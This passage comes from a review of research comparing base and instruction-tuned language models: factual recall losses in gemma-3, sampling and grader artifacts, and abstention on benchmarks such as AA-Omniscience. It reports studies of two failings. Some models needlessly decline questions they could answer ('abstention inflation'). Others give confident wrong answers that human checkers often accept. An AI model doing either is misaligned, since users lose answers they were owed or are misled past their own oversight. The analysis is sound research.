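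Khalil and Mourad take a collapsed ceiling as a sign that the model no longer produces some answers, and a steady ceiling as a sign that it still produces them but chooses badly among its answers. They make a stronger claim about gemma-3-27b, writing that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned".

#### The whole contest

The contest covered six kinds of fact, including the capacity of venues, the winners of awards and the city where a person died. Nearly a fifth of the questions had no answer, for instance when a question asked where someone died and that person was still alive, and an empty reply to these earned full marks. The base gemma-3-27b scored 0.684 overall and the tuned release scored 0.568. The base model was ahead on all six kinds of fact, by 0.203 on questions about area but only 0.012 on which countries share a border.

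Those two entries differed in their software as well as their weights. The base model completed sentences 64 to 256 times per question, and its system kept only the answers that recurred. The tuned release's system collected candidate answers by chat, asked the model a yes-or-no question about each one, and used a fitted statistical model to decide which to keep. Khalil and Mourad later ran both sets of weights through the completion system. For gemma-3-27b, the tuned weights scored 0.085 lower than the base weights, so about three-quarters of the original gap came from the weights and the rest from the interface and surrounding software. The drop was also 0.085 for gemma-3-12b, but it was 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for gemma-2-27b.

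#### Did the tuned models lose the facts?

A gap of 30 points is statistically significant even with only 100 questions. If the two sets of answers came from unrelated questions, the 95% interval would still run from about 18 to 42 points. The 8-point gaps for gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Nemo may not be significant. By McNemar's test, a net difference of eight questions is significant only if there were no more than 16 questions in total on which one version was right and the other wrong, and the published totals are not enough to check this.

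Khalil and Mourad reported only each model's best prompt wording, which they picked using the same 100 questions they scored the models on. They acknowledge that this makes the scores a little too high, and that it helps a model more if its results vary a lot between wordings. If completion prompts suit base models only when the wording is right, the base models may have gained the most. The contest result is safer evidence because the test questions weren't used to choose the prompts and thresholds, and the two gemma-3 models did worse after instruction tuning there too.

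The inference from a lower ceiling to lost facts is the weakest step in the argument. If a model still gives the right area 5% of the time, ten samples will all miss it in about 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power), and the probe will then count the fact as lost. A low ceiling after 8 to 12 samples shows that right answers have become unlikely, which could happen without any facts being lost from the model's weights. It is also unclear what the lower figures measure, because the paper's table labels them as results from the chat interface, while its text attributes them to the completion prompt.

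The experiment also doesn't show that instruction tuning caused the tax. All four tuned models are finished releases, and Khalil and Mourad had no checkpoints from between the training stages, so any part of Google's post-training could have caused the tax on gemma-3. They accept that its size depends on the particular tuning run, since gemma-2-27b, a model of the same size from one generation earlier, showed almost none. A more accurate name for the effect would be "post-training tax on some Gemma models".

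For two gemma-3 models, the tuned weights gave fewer right answers than the base weights under every kind of prompt that Khalil and Mourad tried. The base version is therefore worth testing first for anyone who wants areas, capacities or similar facts from such a model. Khalil and Mourad report that this test takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

### Lost facts or hidden ones

Researchers who study fine-tuning often disagree about whether a fact the model no longer gives is lost or hidden. It is hidden if the model's probabilities or internal states still favour the right answer but its replies don't give it, and lost if nothing in the model favours it any longer.

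#### Tuning by supervised examples alone

Much of the earlier debate was about whether instruction tuning could add knowledge. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned base models themselves, mainly Llama 2, so each tuned model differs from its base model only by supervised training. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

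To see what each method changed, researchers fed the tuned model's reply to the base model piece by piece and measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed. With LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the difference averaged 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. With full fine-tuning, the averages were 1.08 and 0.59. So LoRA had mostly changed how the model started a sentence, and the rest was much as the base model would have written it, whereas full fine-tuning changed the whole reply.

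Full fine-tuning changed the models more than LoRA did, but it did not make their replies more factual. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated Llama 2 models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual than those with full fine-tuning on 326,000. The LoRA models also did better on medical questions than models with full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical examples. Both the method and the dataset differ in these comparisons, but Ghosh and colleagues also found that extra data made little difference to LoRA, which suggests that the method explains the results.

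Some of the errors could be traced to the tuning data. Four experts marked the false or unhelpful phrases in the replies of fully fine-tuned models, and about 72% of those phrases appeared in that data. One model gave "Hooptown U. S. A." as the longest word in English, a nickname from a training example about the city of Spokane. The base model had given high probability to the correct word, so in this case at least, tuning had suppressed the correct answer.

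Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't add knowledge, and that full fine-tuning degrades it. They limit the first claim to the open datasets of the time. That limit matters because Meta's own chat release of Llama-2-7B outscored every model they had tuned. They attribute its higher scores to reinforcement learning or to better and larger data. Some current recipes use far larger datasets than the ones they tested.

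#### Looking inside

More recent work mostly suggests that facts a model seems to forget during tuning are hidden rather than lost. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned facts one after another through fine-tuning. Even when a model answered wrongly about an early fact after twenty later rounds, its probabilities still showed a trace of the right answer. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of base and post-trained models and found that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places. It adapts the base model's representations of them and adds new ones.

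*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that can happen to information that a model's later training no longer rewards. Training may erase the information, reroute it so that it is still there but no longer affects the output, or rescale it so that it takes up less of the model's internal activity but stays in use. In small artificial worlds, where the researchers knew exactly what the model should have learned, post-training mostly rerouted or rescaled the information, and the researchers could still read it out. They saw a similar pattern in open language models.

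A trace that researchers can detect may be useless to someone who only reads the replies. None of these experiments examined the gemma-3 models or questions about areas. The experiments make it plausible that the missing answers are hidden, but they don't show it.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tried to separate knowledge from the skill of answering questions in 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions and had another model turn each option into a plain statement. For example, a question about the capital of Australia would become "The capital of Australia is Sydney", "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and so on. In one test, they gave the model the question and its options and asked for the answer. In the other, they gave it each statement separately, without the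 question, and counted as its answer the statement to which it assigned the highest average probability per token.

Accuracy on the ordinary questions rose steeply with model size, and tuned models reached the same accuracy at smaller sizes than base models. Tuning made little difference on the statements. Bondielli and colleagues infer that tuning mainly improves a model's ability to act on preferences it already has.

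That inference is reasonable, but the statement test isn't very sensitive. The top two statements usually had almost equal probabilities, and accuracy rose only slowly with model size, although larger models surely know a good deal more than small ones. The test could therefore also miss knowledge that tuning adds or removes. The ordinary questions came without worked examples, so the base models' lower scores on them are probably due in part to trouble with the format.

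To test more directly whether the facts were hidden or lost, researchers could briefly retrain the tuned release on other areas, then repeat the area questions that only the base gemma-3-27b answered correctly. If the correct answers return without having been in the new training data, the facts were hidden. If they don't return, loss becomes the better explanation.

### Twenty attempts at a mathematics problem

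Reasoning tests raise a different difficulty, because a model can try a problem several times. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. It used Pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 attempts is correct. The tuned models are again finished releases. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with zero and eight worked examples in the prompt.

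| Pair | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
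| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, often by about 30 points. With eight examples, the gaps nearly closed, and the tuned model led in the three Qwen pairs. One would expect the opposite, since base models are supposed to be the ones that need examples. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on reasoning.

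However, Munjal and colleagues generated the attempts differently for the two versions. For base models, they used CoT decoding, which starts one attempt from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and then always continues with the most probable token, so the attempts differ from the first token on. For tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and 0.05 leaves hardly any randomness. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the model will pick the second only about once in 3,300 times.

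Pass@20 counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct, so it strongly favors models whose attempts vary. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each of 20 independent attempts will solve it at least once 88% of the time. If the attempts are nearly identical, making 20 of them barely improves on the chance of success from one. The table therefore largely compares the best of 20 base-model attempts with a single attempt by the tuned model. Munjal and colleagues say they left using identical sampling methods to future work.

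The required output also differed. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer inside a structured JSON record, while the base models could write freely and a small helper model then picked out the first answer. Something other than arithmetic seems to have gone wrong, because without examples the tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many. Kimi-K2 solves 96% of these problems after seeing eight examples, so it can presumably do grade-school arithmetic without them.

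#### Medical calculations

MedCalc has over 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. Without worked examples, the base model scored 6 to 33 points higher than the tuned model in six of the eight pairs. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that gains from tuning don't carry over to a new field. But the difference in sampling affects these results just as much, and the figures need checking. The base scores for SmolLM3-3B and the Llama 3 model of similar size, which come from different developers, agree to two decimal places in six of seven categories. The scores for the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example match those for Qwen3-8B with none in every category. It seems unlikely that these matches are a coincidence, so the results are weak evidence until someone reruns the test.

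#### A change of grader

The paper's most useful result may be about grading. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems whose answers involve mathematical notation, a standard rule-based grader gave the base Qwen3-14B a score of 88.8 and the tuned release 78.0, a gap of 10.8 points. Math-Verify, another automatic grader, gave the same replies 85.2 and 84.4, a gap of 0.8. For Qwen3-8B, the gap fell from 12.4 points to zero. Nearly all of the apparent loss therefore came from how the first grader parsed the tuned models' notation.

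Neither grader is fully reliable. Munjal and colleagues checked by hand and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a slightly different typesetting command. Both graders also rejected "C" when the reference answer had the letter in brackets.

They also report that tuned models do much worse on MATH-Perturb, which alters problems so that memorised methods no longer work. The tuned Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0 to 39.8 with the first grader, and from 84.4 to 68.1 with Math-Verify. Their table for this test includes no base models, so the drop is not evidence about the effect of tuning.

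### Task, size and prompt

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tasks. They compared base and tuned releases of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on the same questions from twelve benchmarks, counting the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Only the base models had worked examples in their prompts. Tuning brought substantial gains in mathematics. Losses were low to moderate overall, and highest in the groups that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. The culture group covers only a narrow part of culture, since it contains just two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

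They also subtracted the losses that guessing would produce. Suppose a base model gets 70% of four-option questions right and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. It should guess wrong three times for every lucky guess, so the 30% it gets wrong imply that it got another 10% right by luck. If the tuned release gets 25% of all questions wrong, the formula subtracts a quarter of that 10%, or 2.5% of all questions. But the base model didn't know the answers to those lucky questions, and if the tuned release doesn't either, it will get three-quarters of them wrong, or 7.5% of all questions. The correction probably removes too little, so the true losses may be smaller than reported.

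A split between text and calculation also shows up in much smaller tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to choose "a" or "an" to fit a word it had not yet written, and the base models did slightly better. In the other, it had to choose "is" or "are" to fit a number it still had to calculate, and the tuned models did much better. The base models could do the calculation, and gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

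Base models don't always do better on factual tests. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In all six model families, the tuned release did at least as well as its base model, although every model scored poorly. Together with the ListQA result, this suggests that the gemma-3 result reflects a problem with certain releases and certain kinds of fact, possibly exact numbers most of all.

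Model size matters most in mathematics. On MATH-500, graded with Math-Verify, tuning raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 33.6 to 64.2 and that of SmolLM3-3B from 70.2 to 81.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained under 4 points, and Kimi-K2 lost 0.4. The sampling favoured the base models, so the small models' true gains may well be larger, and the large models may also have gained more than these scores suggest. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models also lose fewer of the correct answers they had before tuning. However, size does not guarantee that a model keeps its answers, since gemma-2-27b and gemma-3-27b have the same number of parameters but very different results on areas.

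Sometimes tuning makes no measurable difference to accuracy. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models short stories in which someone moves an object, either in front of its owner or while the owner is away. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence about where the owner thinks the object is, and they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible places. Larger models were more accurate, but instruction tuning did not predict accuracy. Every model received the same completion prompt and none had to produce a formatted answer, so tuned models could not benefit from a different prompt or from better formatting. With only 41 models, the study could also have missed a small effect.

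An apparent gain from tuning is therefore most doubtful when the base model received a bare question and the score depended on the format of the reply. Giving the base model worked examples or a completion prompt will often remove part of the gain, though it didn't in ListQA. For an apparent loss, the first things to check are the sampling and the grader, which explain much of what Munjal and colleagues found. The loss in gemma-3 is the best established of those described here, because it persisted when Khalil and Mourad ran both versions through the same system with the same prompts.

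## Do tuned models give wrong answers where base models gave none?

A model that stops leaving questions unanswered can gain correct and wrong answers at the same time. Zhou and colleagues reported this pattern in *Nature* in 2024, after testing 32 models from three families. The early, untuned models often gave no usable answer, while the later, tuned ones tended to give an "apparently sensible yet wrong" one. It's hard to tell how much of this change came from lost caution and how much from base models not responding to questions in the first place, though much of the press took the change as a sign that chatbots were becoming less reliable.

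Ten of the 32 models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open family built by the BigScience research collaboration. Each model received questions from five sets.

| Set | Questions | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
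| Locality | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transforms | 730 | Reformat or edit a given text | Length and number of edits |

The science questions were multiple choice, but the models answered in free text, so they could still fail to pick an option. Zhou and colleagues used a survey to convert each measure of difficulty into an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail the question. The estimate is 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 93% for naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain.

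Every question came in 15 wordings, which were questions and instructions that a person might plausibly type, based on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and websites. The models had no system prompt (standing instructions before the question) and always output the most probable next token.

Zhou and colleagues labelled each reply correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant reply could be an admission of ignorance, a refusal on ethical grounds, or text that didn't address the question.

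### The nine exact pairs

Most comparisons among the 32 models reveal little about the effect of tuning because the models also differ in pretraining, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 do. But nine pairs, three from LLaMA-2 and six from BLOOM, each consist of a base model and a tuned model with the same pretraining.

The BLOOM pairs come closest to a clean test of instruction tuning, because the tuned models, called BLOOMZ, differ from the base models only in having had supervised tuning on a mixture of tasks. This tuning used between 0.5 and 8.4 billion tokens, at most 2.4% of the number used in pretraining. The LLaMA-2 chat models also went through several kinds of safety training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. A difference within a LLaMA-2 pair could come from any of these stages.

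Zhou and colleagues ran some base models and their tuned versions under different conditions. They ran the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ with its weights compressed to four bits each, but used an online service for its base model. They also used an online service for the LLaMA-2 base models but ran the chat versions on their own machines. The effects of these differences are probably small compared with the changes they report, though the comparison is less exact for the largest BLOOM pair than for the others.

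At similar amounts of training compute, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the base models and gave far more wrong answers. They were also correct more often. The paper's main text gives the direction of these changes but no percentages for individual pairs of base and tuned models. It describes the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly as less pronounced in the LLaMA family than in GPT, though still clear.

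The pattern also appears in BLOOM, so supervised tuning alone can produce it. The LLaMA-2 result is surprising in another way, because one might expect safety training to make a model decline more often. However, the five sets contain little that a safety-trained model would refuse, so that training had little opportunity to affect the results.

Part of the shift from no answer to wrong answers happens without tuning. Among the base models alone, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute. Larger base models seem to give a recognisable answer more often, and many of those answers are wrong.

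#### Wording and difficulty

Tuned models were also less sensitive to wording. Zhou and colleagues checked whether a reply that was correct under one wording was also correct under another, and did the same for replies that were not correct. Their scale runs from 0, where the result under one wording does not help predict the result under another, to 100, where the wording makes no difference. The LLaMA-2 chat models were more stable than their base models, but their results on some questions, including easy ones, still depended heavily on the wording.

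Models gave more wrong answers to harder questions, but avoidance hardly increased with difficulty. A few LLaMA models avoided somewhat more of the harder anagrams and science questions, but the correlation was weak. Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model got 60% right, after adjusting for guessing on the science set. Users therefore had no range of questions in which a model would probably either answer correctly or decline.

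Difficulty here means difficulty for people. A model may do well on a 60-digit sum and badly on a five-letter anagram, so a model that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong might still show a flat line on this scale. The flat line is a problem for users, who must judge by human difficulty when to check an answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can detect its own likely errors.

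### Wrong answers that people accepted

In a second survey, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". They often marked wrong outputs as correct. According to Futurism, they misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues looked for levels of difficulty at which models would rarely give a wrong answer that a person checking it would miss. They found such levels only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both tasks are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can see whether the proposed word uses the right letters. On harder questions the models made more errors, but people's suspicion did not rise in proportion.

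Replacing non-answers with wrong answers is more serious than it appears from the counts. When a question asks for a city, a page of stray text wastes a little of the user's time, but the user can see that it isn't an answer, whereas a wrong city looks as plausible as the right one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical.

Most of the participants were not experts, as the paper acknowledges. A chemist would presumably catch more of the errors in graduate chemistry. But people often ask a model about things they don't know, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

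### What the base models were doing instead

Zhou and colleagues observe that the base models' "avoidant" responses tended to be text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so most of them did not show caution. The tuned models avoided less overall, but a larger share of their avoidant responses were admissions of ignorance. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, though inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

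Tuning trained these models to answer questions but mostly failed to train them to decline when they should. That is a shortcoming, but not a loss of caution, because the base models showed little caution to begin with.

An experiment that gives both models the same plain questions can't show whether tuning made the answers less accurate or only removed the need for a better prompt. Suppose a base model gets 150 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and produces stray text for the other 600. Its tuned version gets 350 right and 600 wrong, and declines 50, so wrong answers have more than doubled. If a better prompt would have drawn 330 right answers and 620 wrong ones from the base model, then the base model would have been wrong about as often as the tuned one, and tuning only removed the need for that prompt. If the better prompt would instead have drawn 450 right answers and 500 wrong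 ones, then tuning made the answers less accurate.

Some of the 15 wordings suited base models well. One addition prompt reads "The sum of 47309068053 and 95464 is", which a base model can continue, and some science prompts end in "Answer:". Zhou and colleagues note that the base models could solve some easy questions only with carefully chosen wordings. Their main figures average over all 15 wordings, including those that suit base models poorly. They have released the prompts, replies and grades, so anyone could repeat the comparison using only the wordings that suit a base model.

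Newer base models leave far fewer questions unanswered when the prompt suits them, and sometimes even when it doesn't. The Qwen2.5 base models that Liu and colleagues tested attempted every question without a template. By a vote across samples, the base gemma-3-27b answered 88 of the 100 area questions from Khalil and Mourad correctly, so it left at most 12 unanswered, though single samples may have failed more often. Worked examples don't always prevent unanswered questions, since some lists were still missing in ListQA.

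Better prompting would therefore probably remove much of the avoidance that Zhou and colleagues recorded in base models, and turn part of it into wrong answers. Their pairs don't show how large that part would be. With good prompts, gemma-3-27b gave mostly right answers, but giving the area of a known place is much easier than adding 100-digit numbers.

Two of the findings don't depend on how anyone prompts the base models, because they concern the tuned models as people use them. Tuned models seldom declined more as questions got harder, and people accepted many wrong answers.

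### Outside experts and the authors' follow-up

On the day the paper appeared, four outside academics commented on it in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the work rigorous but noted that its human participants weren't experts and that it didn't include newer models.

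Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publication. He thought the conclusions probably held for GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had used a similar approach. He was less sure about OpenAI's o1, a new model that reasons at length before answering. When he tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

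Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, objected to the choice of tasks. He said that anagrams, long additions and geographical puzzles are especially hard for language models, and doubted that many people use models for them. Anagrams are hard for a model that takes in text as pieces of words rather than single letters. His objection applies less to the science and transforms sets, which are closer to ordinary use.

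None of the four questioned counting stray text as avoidance, although this choice affects the comparison of base and tuned models more than the models' age does.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues addressed the missing models in an online document with dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the tuned Llama 3.1 405B. The model o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On very hard tasks, the o1 models often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

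These examples show that the failures persisted, but not how common they were, because the document presents selected cases, and those on avoidance come from the hardest 1% of each task. Haya Coll's trials, which point the other way, have the same weakness. The two accounts are compatible, since o1 might solve many more problems than GPT-4 and still try to answer the rest instead of declining.

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the paper's authors, suggested setting a threshold so that a chatbot says it doesn't know when a question is challenging. His co-author Moros-Daval describes work on such a system in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025). Software first estimates the model's confidence in its answer, using either the model's outputs alone or its internal states and probabilities. If the confidence is below a chosen level, say 80%, the system replaces the answer with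 "I don't know".

Moros-Daval also wants such a rule to consider how difficult people find a question. The aim is to create a "safe operating area" of easy questions, where the model either answers correctly or admits that it doesn't know. A rule that only maximises accuracy might decline questions that users find trivial, leaving them unsure what to expect. Because the rule is added after training, it could work even with a model that learned to answer everything during tuning. It depends on the confidence estimate being lower when the answer is wrong.

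### Open models in 2025 and 2026

In more recent tests, researchers directly ask models to decline when they don't know the answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI systems. They used 6,000 hard questions with short factual answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told each model in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

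A grading model labels each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one of the grader's examples, a reply counts as not attempted because it first says the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, even though it then offers two names, one of them right. The SimpleQA template allows more hedging, so the shares of unanswered questions on the two tests are not directly comparable.

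The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals 100 times the threshold score at t = 0.5. Partial answers add nothing to the score. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth out of the 36, because only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The highest score was 4.8.

The other 33 models mostly failed by answering too many questions. Even though the prompt explicitly invited them to decline, only one attempted fewer than 65% of the questions, and it attempted 42%. Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 almost never refused. By late 2025, models refused more often, at least when the prompt asked for refusals, but most still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

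Open models' scores varied a good deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests of ability but poorly here, because when it didn't answer correctly, it often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, a more capable open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Llama gave relatively few correct answers, but it was less likely to give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Zhou and colleagues used the same Llama model as an example of a failure to decline, but their result concerns the hardest sums and anagrams. The result here concerns facts, under a prompt that encourages "I don't know", so the two conflict less than they seem to.

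Larger open models gave more correct answers, but they were not consistently better at declining to answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model's reliability depends on more than scale.

#### Scores from 2026

By April 2026, the leading open models had improved. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives net scores of +6 for Kimi K2.6, +4 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and −10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6's score was slightly above the top score of any model five months earlier. The leading proprietary models had moved further ahead, scoring between +20 and +33.

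When Kimi K2.6 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 39% of the time, compared with 65% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.5. Combined with the published net score of +6, these figures imply that just under a third of all K2.6's replies were correct, just over a quarter were wrong, and the remaining 41% were refusals or partial answers. A finished open model can therefore leave a large share of hard questions unanswered, and the change from K2.5 suggests that developers can considerably shift the balance between wrong answers and refusals from one version to the next.

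Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with a version that leaves out questions most models had come to answer correctly, so newer scores aren't comparable with these. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% correct, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. This share is low mainly because the model answers so many questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

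When LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 8% of the time. This is one of the lowest rates, but it does not measure how much the model knows.

#### Reasoning models and a new kind of non-answer

Training models to reason at length has brought back some of the non-answers that tuning had removed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests three open reasoning models on mathematics problems that have no answer, and counts correct refusals, invented answers, and cases of "cognitive fixation", in which a model neither refuses nor gives an answer.

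| Model | Correct refusal | Invented answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

Two of the three models failed to reach either an answer or a refusal more than half the time. Counting only invented answers would make them look fairly cautious, just as counting stray text as avoidance makes a base model look better than it is. The models could decline far more often than they did by default. When the researchers added guidance in the instructions and a way to stop reasoning early, correct refusals by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and invented answers fell to 15.7%. Accuracy on ordinary problems dropped by only one point.

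### Recent pairs point both ways

All the AA-Omniscience results above come from tuned models. Neither Jackson and colleagues nor the current leaderboard reports a score for the base version of an open model, so the test can't show whether tuning made any of these models more or less likely to give wrong answers. Evidence comparing the base and tuned versions of recent models is limited, and some of it disagrees with Zhou and colleagues.

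In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), tuning made the smaller Gemma models abstain more often, even as their accuracy rose. The difference in abstention disappeared only in the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The tuned models are finished releases, so any part of Google's post-training may have contributed. According to the paper, many of the extra abstentions were a drawback because the models could answer those questions.

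This is the reverse of what happened with BLOOM and LLaMA-2, but the experiments measure different things. The Gemma study counts explicit refusals such as "Unknown". Zhou and colleagues also counted stray text, which base models produce often and tuned models rarely produce. Tuning can reduce stray text and increase explicit refusals in the same model, and a single "unanswered" label would show only the net effect.

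SmolLM3, a recent model, shows the older pattern with only supervised tuning between the two checkpoints. Moon's scores at a threshold of 0.75 fell from +0.16 to −1.08, which allows a rough estimate of the shares of correct and wrong replies. Before supervised tuning, only about a quarter of the replies counted as attempts, which implies that about 23% of all replies were correct and 2% were wrong. Afterwards, the score implies that between 36% and 52% of all replies were wrong.

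Wrong answers rose from about 2% to at least 36% in one stage of training, more than a loss of knowledge could plausibly explain. But the length limit had cut off nearly all of the replies from before that stage. Rerunning the earlier checkpoint with a higher limit would show how many of those replies would have ended in a wrong answer.

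## Do tuned models decline the questions they would get wrong?

Declining helps a user only when the answer would have been wrong. Suppose a model that must answer 1,000 questions gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and a new instruction then lets it decline 200 of them. If it picks the 200 at random, it withholds about 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts stays at about 60%. If it picks only questions it would have got wrong, that accuracy rises to 75%. The refusal rate is 20% either way, so it doesn't show which happened.

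Tuned open models usually do better than chance at declining the questions they would get wrong. But the number of questions they decline depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and hardly at all on how sure the prompt tells them to be. To check whether a model would have got the declined questions wrong, researchers usually ask those questions again without the option to decline.

### An "Unknown" option on true/false questions

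Ling, Liu and colleagues took this approach in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with some facts and a conclusion that was either true or false. Half were artificial problems from FLD that need up to 20 steps of deduction, and half were problems from FOLIO that people wrote in ordinary language. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then received the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

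| Model and test | Accuracy without option | Accuracy with option | Answered "Unknown" | Accuracy lost ÷ share "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 55% |
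| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 57% |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" as a fifth lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to decline and asked again about the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32% of them (32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%). Ling and colleagues call these needless refusals "abstention inflation".

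The 66% probably overstates the share of declined problems that the models would otherwise have answered correctly, because the second request came in the same conversation and included an instruction to pay more attention and an assurance that the problem could be "reasoned out". The last column of the table gives another estimate, the lost accuracy divided by the share of "Unknown" replies, which is between 55% and 60% in all six rows. This is the share of declined problems that the model had originally answered correctly, provided the new option didn't change its answers to the other problems. At 57%, the models would have known only about 14% of the answers to the declined problems and guessed the rest.

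By this estimate, the models mostly declined problems on which their accuracy had been little better than 50%. Their accuracy on the problems they attempted rose from about 79% to 91%. The option to decline therefore helps a user who wants only answers with at least a 60% chance of being right, and harms one who would accept any answer better than a guess.

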